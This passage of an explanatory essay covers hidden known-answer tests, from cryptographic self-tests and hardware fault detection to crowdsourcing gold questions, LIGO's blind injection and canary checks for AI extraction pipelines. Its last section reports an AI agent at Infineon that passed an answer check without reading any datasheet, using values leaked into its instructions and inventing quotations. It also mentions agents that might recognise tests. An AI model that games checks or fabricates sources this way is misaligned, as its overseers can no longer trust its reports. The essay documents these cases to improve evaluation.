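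Under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, these tests ran when the module powered up. Mozilla's *VE 09*, a checklist of that standard's requirements, adds that operators had to be able to repeat them on demand. Repeating them is useful on a server that runs for months, because a fault can develop after the first test.

Petrova and Biggers (2021) wrote self-tests for Android's version of the Linux kernel, following the older standard. For AES, the most widely used encryption algorithm, their code encrypts a fixed message and checks the result, then decrypts it and checks that the original message comes back. They used one test vector and one key size per algorithm. Most of the expected outputs came from established Python packages, so they are unlikely to share a bug with the kernel's code. Developers can also check that the comparison works by turning on a setting that corrupts the first byte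 of a chosen algorithm's result, which should make the test fail.

The kernel contains several implementations of AES. Some of the fast ones for ARM chips use the processor's own AES instructions and share no code with the plain version. Petrova and Biggers test each implementation separately because a pass for one is no evidence that another is correct.

The guidance for FIPS 140-3 keeps changing, most recently on November 20, 2026. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* (2026), the agency removed references to two alternatives to the stored answer in August 2024 because they were impractical in most cases. These were comparing the outputs of independent implementations and building fault detection into the algorithm. Since September 2025, developers may store a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the expected output) instead of the output itself.

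The Go programming language uses this option in its self-test for ML-KEM, a recent method for agreeing on secret keys, designed to resist quantum computers. Storing the full answers would add several kilobytes to every program. The test uses one of ML-KEM's parameter sets and covers both a valid message and one the algorithm should reject. The second case resembles an invoice canary whose right answer is "not found".

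A hashed answer key might also suit canary facts, because an agent that found the file couldn't copy the answers from it. But the agent could still guess amounts of money, since there are only a million amounts below 10,000 euros, to the cent, and a computer can hash them all in about a second.

### Checking new keys without a stored answer

A stored answer can't be used to check a newly generated key, because the key is random. The module runs a pairwise consistency test instead. In NIST's description of the test for ML-KEM, the module encapsulates a secret with the new public key, recovers it with the private key, and checks that the two copies match. NIST clarified in September 2025 that the standard's requirement for this test does not apply to imported keys.

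A round-trip test, such as encrypting a message and then decrypting it, checks an invariant, which is a relation that must hold among correct outputs. The test doesn't need to know the correct answer, but it can miss two errors that cancel out. Suppose a faulty program adds 1 to every byte after encrypting a message and subtracts 1 before decrypting it. Every message comes back intact, but a correct program can't read the encrypted version. For some algorithms, FIPS 140-2 accepted a round trip, such as signing a message and verifying the signature, in place of a comparison with a stored answer, but FIPS 140-3 does not.

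### Self-tests and validation suites

The self-test is only a small part of the testing. Before NIST validates a module, its algorithms must be certified under the separate Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP), in which an accredited laboratory tests each algorithm on a much larger set of inputs. Developers also have their own test suites. Petrova and Biggers describe the Linux kernel's as "meant to do proper testing", whereas their self-tests had to run quickly every time a phone starts. When Biggers (2026) submitted ML-KEM self-tests for the Linux kernel, he also kept them separate from the main suite because the requirements were so different.

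A single test vector can still catch many errors. AES repeatedly replaces bytes using a 256-entry lookup table. With a 128-bit key, encrypting one 16-byte block takes 160 lookups. If one entry is wrong, a one-block test has about a 47% chance of using it, and a four-block test has about a 92% chance. AES also spreads any early change through the whole block, so most errors would make the result completely different from the stored answer. A single vector is therefore a good test for a badly compiled program or a damaged file, but not for a bug that only certain inputs trigger.

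A larger suite can also have mistakes in its answer key. In August 2024, on the day NIST published its standards for ML-KEM and two other quantum-resistant algorithms, Celi (2024), who manages the CAVP, announced that test vectors were available. Within an hour, a reader replied that he could not find the changes made between the draft and final standards, but said he might be missing something. If he was right, a correct implementation of the final standard could have failed the tests. An invoice company risks a similar false alarm if it changes a rule, such as how it rounds converted amounts, without updating its canaries.

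### Bugs that the official tests missed

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short fingerprint. Mouha and Celi (2020) reported in *Extending NIST's CAVP Testing of Cryptographic Hash Function Implementations* that an input of about 4 GiB or more caused an infinite loop in 11 of the 12 hash functions in Apple's CoreCrypto library. The bug also affected operations that depend on hashing, including the Ed25519 signature scheme, and it was present in every version of the library that had a current FIPS 140-2 validation.

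NIST's official tests could not have found the bug, because their longest input was 65,535 bits, or about 8 kilobytes. The inputs that triggered it were over 500,000 times as long. Mouha and Celi introduced the Large Data Test, which uses inputs of several gigabytes. This bug caused an infinite loop, which is noticeable, but the old tests would also have missed a bug that returned a wrong fingerprint for a large file.

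Another flaw was in code by the designers of SHA-3, a hash function that NIST chose through a public competition. It entered their code in January 2011 and remained until 2022, by which time Python and PHP had adopted the code. An attacker could use the flaw to write data outside the memory set aside for it, and so run programs of their choice or construct two files with the same hash.

This flaw depended on how the input was divided as well as on its size. Programs often hash a large file in pieces, with one call to start, one for each piece and one to get the result. The error occurred when a short piece came before a piece of nearly 4 GiB. A test that supplied the same data in one piece would have passed. NIST's researchers responded with the Init-Update-Final Test, named after the three kinds of call.

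Mouha, Raunak and colleagues (2017), in *Finding Bugs in Cryptographic Hash Function Implementations*, had already used a different kind of test to find faults in the reference implementations submitted to the SHA-3 competition. They checked relations that any hash function should satisfy: changing any bit of the message should change the fingerprint, changing bits beyond the end of the message should not, and processing a message in pieces should give the same result as processing it whole. Their method for choosing combinations of inputs made the set of tests several orders of magnitude smaller without missing any of the faults.

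These tests found bugs in 41 of the 86 implementations. One bug was in every submitted version of BLAKE, a finalist in the competition, and had gone unnoticed for seven years. It let an attacker easily alter a message without changing its hash, which a hash function is supposed to prevent.

Stored vectors are especially weak for testing a reference implementation, since designers often use that implementation to produce the vectors. Any bug that affects a vector then becomes part of the expected answers. Checking relations between outputs avoids this problem, but it can't replace the stored answers, because a program that computed a different but good hash function would satisfy all three relations.

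### Processors that give wrong answers

Silent data corruption occurs when a processor calculates something wrongly and leaves no error message or log entry. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022), a paper by engineers at Meta, describes a machine that calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156.24, which caused rows to go missing from a database. Meta has seen hundreds of such cases and estimates the rate at about one device in a thousand. Engineers once expected about one in a million, because they were thinking of random errors from cosmic rays.

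The faults often depend on the numbers involved. Dixit and colleagues illustrate this with a chip that correctly calculates 3 × 5 as 15 but gives 10 for 3 × 4. Repeating the 3 × 5 test would not reveal the fault. The decimal-comma fault likewise affects only certain amounts.

Errors can also depend on voltage, clock speed and temperature, so a chip may calculate correctly in one data centre but not in another. Chips also wear out. In one experiment, engineers ran the same calculation on a device every day, and it failed only after six months. A chip that passed every test at the factory therefore needs testing for as long as it is in use.

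### Fleetscanner and Ripple

Meta tests its processors with two tools that compare results with known answers. Fleetscanner runs when a machine is already out of service for maintenance, such as a software upgrade or repair. Its tests take minutes and can use the whole machine. Machines that fail a test are quarantined for investigation. Ripple runs tests lasting milliseconds alongside live work. Engineers had to adapt the tests and study each type of workload so that Ripple would not slow it down.

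Dixit and colleagues compared the two on one family of processor defects, using about three years of data.

| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| When it runs | During maintenance | Alongside live work |
| Number of tests | About 68 million in total | About 2.5 billion a month |
| Share of detected defects that it found | 93% | 77% |
| Share that only this tool found | 23% | 7% |
| Time to find the 70% that both found | About 6 months | About 15 days |

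Ripple finds faults faster because it doesn't have to wait for maintenance. Meta calculated that a machine went through a Fleetscanner test only once every 180 days on average, so a fault that began just after a test could corrupt work until the next one. Most of the faults that only Ripple found appear when a processor switches rapidly between test instructions and ordinary work, which doesn't happen during a long, uninterrupted test. Fleetscanner also found faults that Ripple missed, because detecting them took longer or more intrusive tests than Ripple could run.

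The percentages are shares of the defects that at least one of the tools found, so they don't measure how many both missed. If the tools worked independently, their overlap would imply a total of 93 × 77/70, or about 102 defects for every 100 found, leaving about two undetected. The true number of missed defects could be much higher, because Ripple's tests are adapted from the tests that Meta runs on idle machines, so each tool is more likely to miss the defects that the other misses.

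In 2025, Meta reported that Fleetscanner was covering all its machines every 45 to 60 days, and Ripple within days. It also described a third tool, Hardware Sentinel, which analyses the errors that applications produce in normal use, instead of running tests, to find processor cores with unusual error patterns. Meta reports that this outperforms its test-based methods by 41%, although the announcement doesn't define the measure. The advantage is plausible, because live applications run far more combinations of numbers and instructions than any test set. But the tool can flag a fault only after it has disrupted real work, and only if the disruption produces an error that the tool can detect.

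### ByteDance's 23 defective GPUs

Faulty chips can also damage AI models during training, which may use thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most of the calculation) for months. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's experience with 16,000 GPUs, where hardware failed about every 2.78 hours and silent corruption caused 1.4% of the failures, or about one case every eight days. Google reports one every week or two.

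Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's data centres. Ten had failed offline stress tests that used real workloads. The other 13 were found during training, when a program crashed or the results looked wrong. In one case, a GPU miscounted some data, and the program crashed later, at a line of code that was correct. In another, engineers ran the same training job ten times from the same starting point. The loss, a measure of the model's error, suddenly jumped in some runs but not in others, and at different steps. Such errors can mislead engineers, who usually suspect the software first and can spend weeks looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

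Testing before deployment caught only a quarter of the defects. Another quarter appeared in the first two months of use, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year. Once a GPU began to make errors, it usually made them increasingly often. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

The errors had different triggers on different GPUs. Four GPUs made mistakes when multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI training. One was wrong only with ordinary 32-bit numbers, and another only with more precise 64-bit numbers. The other two were wrong in both of those formats and two others, but correct in the 16-bit formats common in AI. In a separate test of three GPUs with 32-bit numbers, two made errors with inputs of any size, and the third only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. The third GPU's results were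 off by less than 0.001 on average, an error small enough to disappear in later calculations. Temperature, clock speed and the built-in memory checks all looked normal.

When the researchers replayed the work that had first raised suspicion, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays. At the lower rate, it would take about 300 million replays to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A fixed-length stress test is therefore a poor way to decide whether a GPU is fit for use.

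ByteDance's SDCHunter finds defective GPUs without stored answers. When something looks wrong in a training job, it replays the job from its last saved state with the same model, data and order of operations, giving the same data to each half of the machines. Because ByteDance has made its training fully repeatable, healthy machines should produce bit-for-bit identical results. SDCHunter compares hashes of the results that pass between stages of the model. If one group of machines produces hashes that differ from the rest, engineers remove that group and restart training, usually within an hour. If there are only two results and no majority, a third set of healthy machines breaks the tie.

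SDCHunter then continues the search for the individual GPU offline. It replays the faulty step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, and compares every intermediate result to find the first that differs. Doing this on the whole cluster would be far too slow, because checking after every small operation makes a job take nearly eight times as long. Checking only where machines exchange data adds about 4% to the running time. Detailed monitoring can also hide the fault, as errors on two of the GPUs became less frequent when the researchers recorded more of the calculation, probably because the recording changed its timing.

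Zheng and colleagues compared SDCHunter with other methods on GPUs with confirmed defects.

| Method | Defective GPUs found |
|---|---|
| Hardware Sentinel | 17.5% |
| GPU-Burn, a standard stress test | 20% |
| Watching the loss and similar measures | 25% |
| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors | 37.5% |
| Checking training values against calculated limits | 50% |
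| SDCHunter | 100% |

Each of the three synthetic tests (GPU-Burn, the diagnostic tools and PEPPA-X) missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. Hardware Sentinel did worst of all. This doesn't necessarily contradict Meta's figures, because Meta uses it to find faulty processor cores from application errors, whereas a GPU's logs usually show nothing unusual until after the corruption has happened.

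SDCHunter's perfect score is partly circular. The percentages appear to be based on the 40 defective GPUs that the system itself had identified at ByteDance by the time of the study, so a GPU that every method missed would not be counted. In a fairer test, researchers planted errors in a training job by changing some of the numbers. SDCHunter caught 91% of these errors, on average three steps after they occurred. Checking against calculated limits caught 33%, and watching the loss caught 16%. SDCHunter also relies on someone or something noticing a problem before it starts a replay, so a fault that makes a model only slightly worse might never trigger one.

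Zheng and colleagues considered running a small diagnostic model on suspect machines, which would have been simpler and used fewer resources. They decided against it because a different model would use different operations and numbers, and so might not trigger the fault. Meta runs a known model for a few steps to check its training hardware, but acknowledges that this confirms correct results only for those values and inputs.

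### What carries over to AI pipelines

ByteDance removes suspect machines first and looks for the cause later. An invoice company can do something similar. If the "1.234,50" canary comes back as 1.23 after extraction, staff can enter invoices that use the continental number format by hand that day while the pipeline processes the rest. This is possible only if the company has tested each step separately and recorded which model version, settings and server processed each canary.

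The code that checks the canaries can act like the encryption module's error state by holding back the finance report until they pass, although blocking an AI agent that has already acted on a wrong result is more complicated. It's worth testing the block, as Petrova and Biggers's setting allows, by deliberately corrupting one canary's result and confirming that no report goes out.

The hash function bugs are a reason to vary the length of the canaries as well. The company should add a very long invoice, and one that the pipeline has to split between the amount and the currency. It can also test real invoices, for which it has no answer key, by editing them and checking that the output changes as expected. If someone adds 10 euros to one line item and to the total, the supplier's sum should rise by 10 euros. Rewording the footer should not change the output.

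Each of Meta's two testing tools found faults that the other missed, which is a reason to use both live canaries and a replayed test set. When a real invoice is processed incorrectly, the company should keep everything needed to replay it, including the document, the prompt, the model version, any outside data and the other invoices in the batch, because a simplified copy may lack whatever caused the error. An exact replay may become impossible if the company rents its model, because the provider can change or withdraw it.

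Other parts of these methods depend on exact outputs. One wrong bit in AES output proves that something is broken, but a language model's wording can change from run to run without any fault. Comparing two copies of a system is also less useful for AI. ByteDance can find a worn-out GPU by comparison because its results differ from those of its neighbours. The decimal-comma fault is in the extraction step itself, so two healthy servers running that step would both output 1.23.

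AES also has a formal specification that defines the correct output for every key and input, so anyone can write an independent implementation and use it to generate as many test vectors as they like. No such document defines the correct reading of every invoice. A person has to decide the answer to each new kind of canary, and some cases, such as a bare "$" on an invoice with two addresses, are open to dispute. A language model also lacks the structure that lets a few blocks of AES test nearly the whole algorithm, so a pipeline that reads "1.234,50" correctly may still fail on "1 234,50", the same amount as a French supplier would write it.

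## How are hidden test items used to check people and strangers' computers?

A worn-out chip handles a test calculation the same way as any other, but a person paid by the task may not. If workers can tell which questions have known answers, they can answer those carefully and rush through the rest, so their test scores don't show how well they did the real work. Companies that pay strangers to label data, and scientists who borrow strangers' computers, therefore hide their test items.

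### Gold questions in paid online work

On a crowdsourcing platform, a company divides a large job into small tasks and pays many people a little for each. Some of the tasks are gold questions, the crowdsourcing version of canary facts. If a worker gets too many of them wrong, the company can discard that worker's answers and remove them from the job.

*All That Glitters is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) describes the default settings of the CrowdFlower platform. New workers took a quiz of ten gold questions. After that, each page of ten tasks contained one gold question, and workers had to get at least 70% of their gold questions right. That pass mark is lenient, since someone guessing on ten yes-or-no questions would reach it 17% of the time. Different workers could get the same gold questions, so the company didn't have to write a new one for every page. In what Checco and colleagues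 call a realistic job, 2,000 real tasks come with a pool of 100 gold questions, an extra 5%.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions each worker gets should be about the square root of the number of labels they provide. A worker who labels 100 items would get 10 gold questions and one who labels 2,500 would get 50, so the share falls from 10% to 2%. The rule comes from research on tasks such as estimating a product's price, where the aim is to measure each worker's accuracy before combining their answers. It is less suitable for catching rare mistakes, because by the formula used earlier for canaries, ten gold questions would reveal a 5% error rate only 40% of the time.

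Gold questions are expensive because experts usually supply the answers. In 2011, Oleson and colleagues proposed programmatic gold, in which a program takes items known to be correct and introduces errors of known types. For example, the program could make two copies of a correct invoice record, swapping two digits of the total in one and changing the currency in the other. If a reviewer approves either copy, the company knows exactly which error they missed. The set also needs unaltered records, to expose a reviewer who rejects everything. Hettiachchi and colleagues report that programmatic gold can increase the share of gold questions without increasing costs.

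Gold questions are harder to write for people who compare chatbot replies to produce training data for language models, because many comparisons have no right answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend choosing comparisons that have highly certain answers and the same format as the ordinary ones. In their experiments with paid workers, these questions revealed more about the workers' behaviour than a standard survey check that tells people which answer to select.

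Liu and colleagues also show mathematically that extra gold questions help less when workers respond to incentives. If a worker's effort is fixed, the chance of misjudging it falls exponentially as the number of questions, *n*, grows. If workers choose their effort based on the test and the bonus, the company's disadvantage from being unable to see that effort shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*). Going from 100 to 400 questions would reduce that disadvantage by a factor of about 2.3.

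### How workers can recognise repeated questions

A small pool of gold questions takes little work to prepare, but each gold question appears far more often than each real task. Suppose the job with 2,000 real tasks and 100 gold questions needs three answers to each real task, and each worker takes the quiz and completes one page. Collecting the 6,000 real answers takes about 667 workers. Each worker answers 11 gold questions, so each gold question appears about 73 times, while each real task appears only three times. No worker sees the same gold question twice, but workers who compare the questions they saw can work out which ones keep recurring.

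Checco and colleagues simulated this with records from two real jobs in which people classified sentences from political texts. They assumed that all the workers shared what they saw, answered the likely gold questions as they had in reality, and guessed at any gold question they failed to recognise. In one job, an unusually high 12.4% of the questions were gold, and they looked just like the others. When the researchers removed some of the records to imitate cheaper versions of this job, with fewer gold questions or fewer answers per task, workers could eventually skip about eight questions in ten. In the other job, where 4.3% of the questions were gold, they could skip about half. The workers' average accuracy on gold questions stayed above 70% in both jobs.

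The assumption that every worker cooperates is extreme. If only half took part, their accuracy by the end of the job could at best match what full cooperation would achieve halfway through.

Enlarging the pool as a defence is expensive. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of the job. Collecting more answers per task made little difference. Penalising workers who answer too quickly would also punish honest workers who are fast. Keeping the same workers for longer is more promising. If each worker in the example completed ten pages instead of one, 67 workers would be enough, and each gold question would appear about 13 times instead of 73. Programmatic gold helps only if the new questions differ substantially, because people can group near-copies.

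### When the file gives the answer away

A worker may also find the answer to a gold question without doing the task. In *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, Naderi and Cutler (2025) studied workers who were supposed to watch two versions of a video clip and rate the second from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better). A damaged clip often has a smaller file than the original, so a worker could give the expected answer by comparing file sizes.

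To find out whether anyone did, the researchers invited 26 workers who had behaved suspiciously in earlier studies and gave them four versions of the same gold questions. One was the original, one swapped the good and damaged clips, and one used random file names. For the fourth, the researchers re-encoded the damaged clips so that they looked the same as before but had larger files than the good clips. Fifteen workers failed only this version, and three more failed at least one question in every version. The fifteen had evidently relied on file size or a related figure, such as data per second.

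Naderi and Cutler then wrote gold questions whose answers didn't match the file details. In a new test, each session contained two sets of these questions, one for rejecting unreliable submissions and one for measuring the accuracy of the rest. They rejected 38.8% of submissions using the first set. In the accepted submissions, workers passed the second set's questions 97.5% of the time.

The new questions also changed the study's findings. Workers rated 40 clips at three levels of compression. The lightest level loses nothing, and the effect of the middle level should in theory be invisible, so both should score about 0.

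| Gold questions used | No loss | Light compression | Heavier compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.738 | −1.601 | −1.618 |
| Original | −0.016 | −1.915 | −2.008 |
| Redesigned | 0.023 | −0.091 | −0.188 |

The original gold questions would have led researchers to conclude that light compression makes videos look much worse. The score with these questions was even further from 0 than the score without any. Perhaps the questions removed careless workers and kept the ones who consistently checked the file size.

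An operator can run the same kind of test on a canary invoice by changing the file name, the creation date and the software that produced the file, but not the page itself. If the pipeline gets the original right and the altered copy wrong, it was probably getting the answer from the file details.

### Showing workers the answers

After answering a visible gold question, workers learn that it was a test and whether they got it right. The aim is to improve their work as well as measure it.

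Hettiachchi and colleagues tried this on a task in which people drew boxes around all the faces in a photograph. The photographs had up to 14 faces, and workers became less accurate as the number rose. The researchers tested five remedies: paying per face, paying bonuses afterwards, splitting the task into parts, having workers improve on each other's answers, and visible gold. Only visible gold improved quality. The best version tested workers at the start and at intervals, varied the testing, and added warnings and bonuses. It raised accuracy by 7.5% over the same task without visible gold, and by 5.7% over the task with a basic version of visible gold.

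Workers who misunderstand a task benefit most from this kind of feedback, because a secret test would only reject them. But Hettiachchi and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that the choice of examples can bias later answers. Workers can also share the answers they have seen, so a company that wants an independent measure of quality needs a separate hidden set, like the one Naderi and Cutler kept for measuring accuracy.

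### Ringers hidden in a search

Volunteer computing projects split a large calculation among volunteers' computers. SETI@home, for example, used hundreds of thousands of computers to search radio telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. Anyone can join, so some participants may submit false results to climb the project's rankings, get paid for work they haven't done, or sabotage the project. Checksums, short numbers that reveal accidental damage to data, offer little protection. A saboteur can take the program apart and learn to produce a valid checksum for a false result, as Sarmenta notes in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*.

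Cheating is especially easy in a search. Suppose a project is looking for the one key that produces a certain output, and it sends each computer a million keys to try. Nearly always, none of them works, so a computer can correctly report that it found nothing without trying any keys. The project can detect the cheating only by repeating the search.

*Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) proposed planting results, called ringers, that the project has computed in advance. The project might choose five of the million keys at random, calculate their outputs, and add these to the real target. The computer receives all six targets, without being able to tell which is real, and must return every key that produces one of them. The method works when the calculation is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse, so that the computer can find the five keys only by trying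 them.

A computer that tries half of its keys has a 3% chance of finding all five ringers, because (1/2)^5 is about 0.03. One that skips only a tenth of its keys will find all five 59% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the project would need 29 ringers. Making them takes the project only 29 calculations, compared with the million it assigns to the computer.

The number of ringers should also be secret. If a dishonest participant knows there are five, their computer can stop when it finds the fifth. On average, this happens after five-sixths of the keys, so the participant avoids a sixth of the work and still returns all the ringers. The project can prevent this by varying the number of ringers from one set of keys to the next.

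### Spot-checking and the saboteur's chances

Many calculations have no targets to hide a ringer among. For these, Sarmenta proposes spot-checking, in which the project occasionally gives a computer work whose correct result the project already knows or will verify. If the computer gets it wrong, the project discards all of that computer's earlier results and, where possible, bans it.

Let *q* be the share of pieces that are spot checks, and *s* the share of pieces for which a saboteur returns a bad result. The chance that a piece exposes the saboteur is *qs*, so the chance of going undetected for *n* pieces is (1 − *qs*)^*n*. If 10% of the pieces are spot checks and the saboteur falsifies 20% of the results, the chance of going undetected for 100 pieces is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The checks make the calculation take 1/(1 − *q*), or 1.11, times as long. Having a second computer repeat every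 piece would at least double the time.

The table shows what happens over 100 pieces when 10% are spot checks. The last column multiplies the number of bad results by the saboteur's chance of not being caught, because the project throws out the results of any saboteur it catches.

| Share of results falsified | Chance of surviving | Approximate bad results accepted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.003% | 0.003 |
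| 20% | 13% | 2.7 |
| 10% | 37% | 3.7 |
| 5% | 61% | 3.0 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.9 |

A saboteur who falsifies about one result in ten does the most damage, while one who falsifies everything does almost none. In general, saboteurs do the most harm by planning about 1/*q* bad results in total, however long the job is. On average, about 1/(*qe*) bad results get through, or 3.7 in this example, where *e* is about 2.718. If the project gives each computer more work, these errors make up a smaller share of the results.

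Much of this protection depends on the ban. Suppose a fifth of the computers belong to saboteurs. If each computer handles 100 pieces and a ban lasts for the whole job, Sarmenta's formula gives a worst average error rate of about 0.9%. If saboteurs can leave after 20 pieces and rejoin under new names, the limit rises to about 10%.

To reach lower error rates, Sarmenta combines spot-checking with voting, in which several computers do the same piece of work. The project estimates the probability that each result is correct from the number of computers that agree on it and the number of spot checks they have passed. It keeps assigning the piece to more computers until this probability is high enough. In simulations where saboteurs controlled a fifth of the computers, this method reached an error rate of one in a million and made the calculation take about three times as long. Sarmenta calculates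 that voting alone would make it take more than 32 times as long.

All these figures assume that saboteurs can't recognise the spot checks. If they can, they answer the checks correctly, falsify the rest, and always survive.

### The Big Dog, a planted gravitational wave

LIGO in the United States and Virgo in Italy are detectors for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space caused by events such as collisions between black holes. In 2010 nobody had yet detected one, so the scientists had no real examples to practise on. They often tested their equipment and software with simulated signals, but they usually knew about them in advance. According to LIGO's account, the analysts agreed to a more demanding test in which a few colleagues could secretly add simulated signals to the data. The number could be zero, and the details would stay in a sealed envelope until the searches were complete.

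GWOSC's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections* lists a strong planted signal on September 16, 2010, which became known as the Big Dog. The scientists alerted partners who operated robotic telescopes and an X-ray satellite, which took pictures of the sky over the following days, according to Laser Focus World's *False alarm raises integrity of LIGO report*. A search designed for colliding stars and black holes gave an estimate that noise would produce a signal this strong only once in 7,000 years. The signal did not qualify as a detection in a more general search for short bursts.

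The scientists wrote a paper announcing the discovery. According to Fairhurst's *The Big Dog “GW event”!*, the collaborations had just approved the paper when their managers revealed, at a meeting in California in March 2011, that the signal was fake.

The team that planted the signal moved the detectors' mirrors as a real wave would, so the test covered the instruments as well as the software. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) adds that the test was also meant to check how the scientists evaluated a possible discovery. A later talk by LIGO (2017) describes the effect on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Some scientists were tempted to think of a Nobel Prize, and others to dismiss the signal as a plant. Both groups had reason to doubt themselves because the envelope might or might not contain a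 signal.

The team had generated the planted signal with old software, which mistakenly reversed its sign in one of the data streams. After the reveal, the analysts removed the signal from the data before calculating how rare such events must be.

*Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) describes an earlier blind test that was less complete. One planted signal fell in a period of ground vibration near a detector, and a data-quality rule excluded that period from the main search. The scientists had planned to look for strong signals in the excluded data too, but someone revealed the answers first. They later found the signal there, but the exercise could no longer test how they would have handled it without knowing about it. The answers should stay hidden until people have finished every step the test is meant to cover.

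Blind tests also make people doubt real events. When LIGO detected its first gravitational wave in September 2015, the scientists had to make sure that nobody had planted the signal. Keith Riles, a physicist at the University of Michigan, remembers a colleague asking for confirmation that it was not a blind injection.

The invoice company could test its finance staff the same way it tests its software, by telling only two or three people which suppliers are invented. One of those people would need the authority to stop a payment.

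### Cheating workers and honest but faulty ones

Several of these precautions matter only if the worker might cheat. A computer with an accidental fault won't stop searching after the fifth ringer, and an honest viewer won't look up file sizes. LIGO's test had to be secret even though its scientists weren't trying to cheat, because people who know a signal is fake can't show how they would judge a real one.

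Spot checks work whatever the cause of an error, but they take much longer to find a computer that rarely makes errors than one that often does. *Characterizing Result Errors in Internet Desktop Grids* (Kondo, Araujo and colleagues, 2006) analysed three months of results from about 600 volunteers' computers. About 35% of the computers returned at least one bad result, but the average error rate was only 0.2%. Both figures are probably underestimates, because they include only results with an invalid format or an impossible value.

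Among the computers that returned errors, the worst 10% produced 70% of the bad results. Their average error rate was 3.35%, compared with 0.1% for the other 90%. If 10% of the work consists of spot checks, a computer with the higher error rate has a 3.5% chance of completing 1,000 pieces of work without failing a check, compared with 90% for a computer with the lower rate.

Banning every computer that makes a mistake makes sense against saboteurs, but it is wasteful when the faults are occasional. Kondo and colleagues calculate that the project would lose about 40% of its valid results this way. Banning only the worst tenth would remove 70% of the errors and lose less than 5% of the valid results. A good record is also weak evidence that a computer will stay reliable, since about half of the computers that made errors in one period had made none in the period before.

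Honest workers may also be unable to see the problem. In one of Naderi and Cutler's experiments, 67% of the 46 workers were using a remote desktop, controlling a distant computer and seeing its screen over the internet. The connection compresses the video again and can make it stutter. These workers failed to notice even severe freezing in the clips, perhaps because they blamed their connection. The researchers built a screening test that combined two comparisons involving frozen clips with a count of the frames the worker's computer had dropped. Of the people who passed, 86% were not using a remote desktop. The test works because it includes the defect that a bad connection hides, and it would work even on someone who knew they were taking it.

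An extraction step that misreads "1.234,50" has an unintentional fault, like the worker with the bad connection. If the step keeps no memory between batches, the company can use the same canary every day and still detect the fault. If an AI agent can recognise a test or look up its answer, the company needs the precautions designed for cheating workers.

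## When does a pipeline pass its canaries and still get the real work wrong?

Even when canaries are hidden so well that a pipeline processes them exactly like real items, it can pass every one and still deliver a wrong report.

### Canaries that are easier than the real work

Test items tend to be short and clean, while the real work is often long and messy. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much this matters by having 19 models edit real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, cooking and crystallography. Every edit had an inverse. For example, a model splits a non-profit's ledger into a file for each expense category and then, in a fresh session, merges the files back in date order. A perfect model would recover the original ledger, so any difference in content is damage. Ten round trips make 20 edits.

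With documents of about 1,000 tokens, GPT 5.4 scored 97% for similarity to the original after two edits. With documents of 10,000 tokens and 20 edits, it scored 60%. A company that planted only short documents and checked them after two edits would have seen a score of 97% while delivering work that scored 60%. An easy test can also lead a company to choose the wrong model. GPT 5 scored slightly higher than Kimi K2.5 after two edits (91.5% against 91.1%), but much lower after 20 (48.3% against 64.1%).

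The subject matters as much as the length. Seventeen of the 19 models edited Python code without meaningful loss, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met the study's 98% standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. Even so, a canary in an easy format would overstate a model's reliability in a hard one.

The wording of a canary question also matters. *FramingQA* (2026) found that models answer inconsistently about the same fact when the question assumes a right or a wrong answer. A correct answer to "Is the total 1,234.50 euros?" is therefore weak evidence that the pipeline will get the total right when asked to find it.

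Canaries are less likely to be easier than the real work if the operator copies them from real items, including the longest and messiest. The operator can also compare the canaries' failure rate with the error rate from a random audit. If the audit finds errors in 5% of invoices but canaries meant to be representative fail only 0.5% of the time, the canaries are too easy. This comparison works only for errors common enough to turn up in the audit. ByteDance's engineers had the same problem with faulty GPUs, most of which passed the standard synthetic tests.

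### Right answers from a broken process

A check on the answer can't show how the pipeline got it. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes a case at the chipmaker Infineon, where engineers use an AI agent to extract values from datasheets, which list an electronic component's properties and limits. A test to compare models for this service used 25 claims from the datasheets of a barometer, a light sensor and a current sensor. The agent had tools for opening a datasheet, moving between sections, searching the text and extracting tables. Code then compared the agent's values with an answer key.

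A Qwen model passed the answer check on every claim without calling any tools, so it never opened a datasheet. The cause was a setting that forced answers into a fixed format. On Anthropic's models the setting applied only to the final reply, but the server running Qwen applied it from the first token, so the model could not write the token that begins a tool call. It still filled in the form, with correct values and invented quotations from the datasheet. A person discovered the failure only by reading the log of tool calls. After the engineers changed how the agent submitted its answers, Qwen began to read the datasheets.

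A later code review found that the agent's instructions had contained the expected values, which probably explains Qwen's perfect score. After the engineers closed the leak, a newer version of Qwen, with no document to read, gave values for five claims and got none right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave values for 17 in the same test and got seven right, each with an invented quotation. Six of the seven concerned the barometer, the most widely documented of the three components, so the model was probably recalling public information. A canary with an invented value would have exposed answers from memory, but not answers copied from the instructions.

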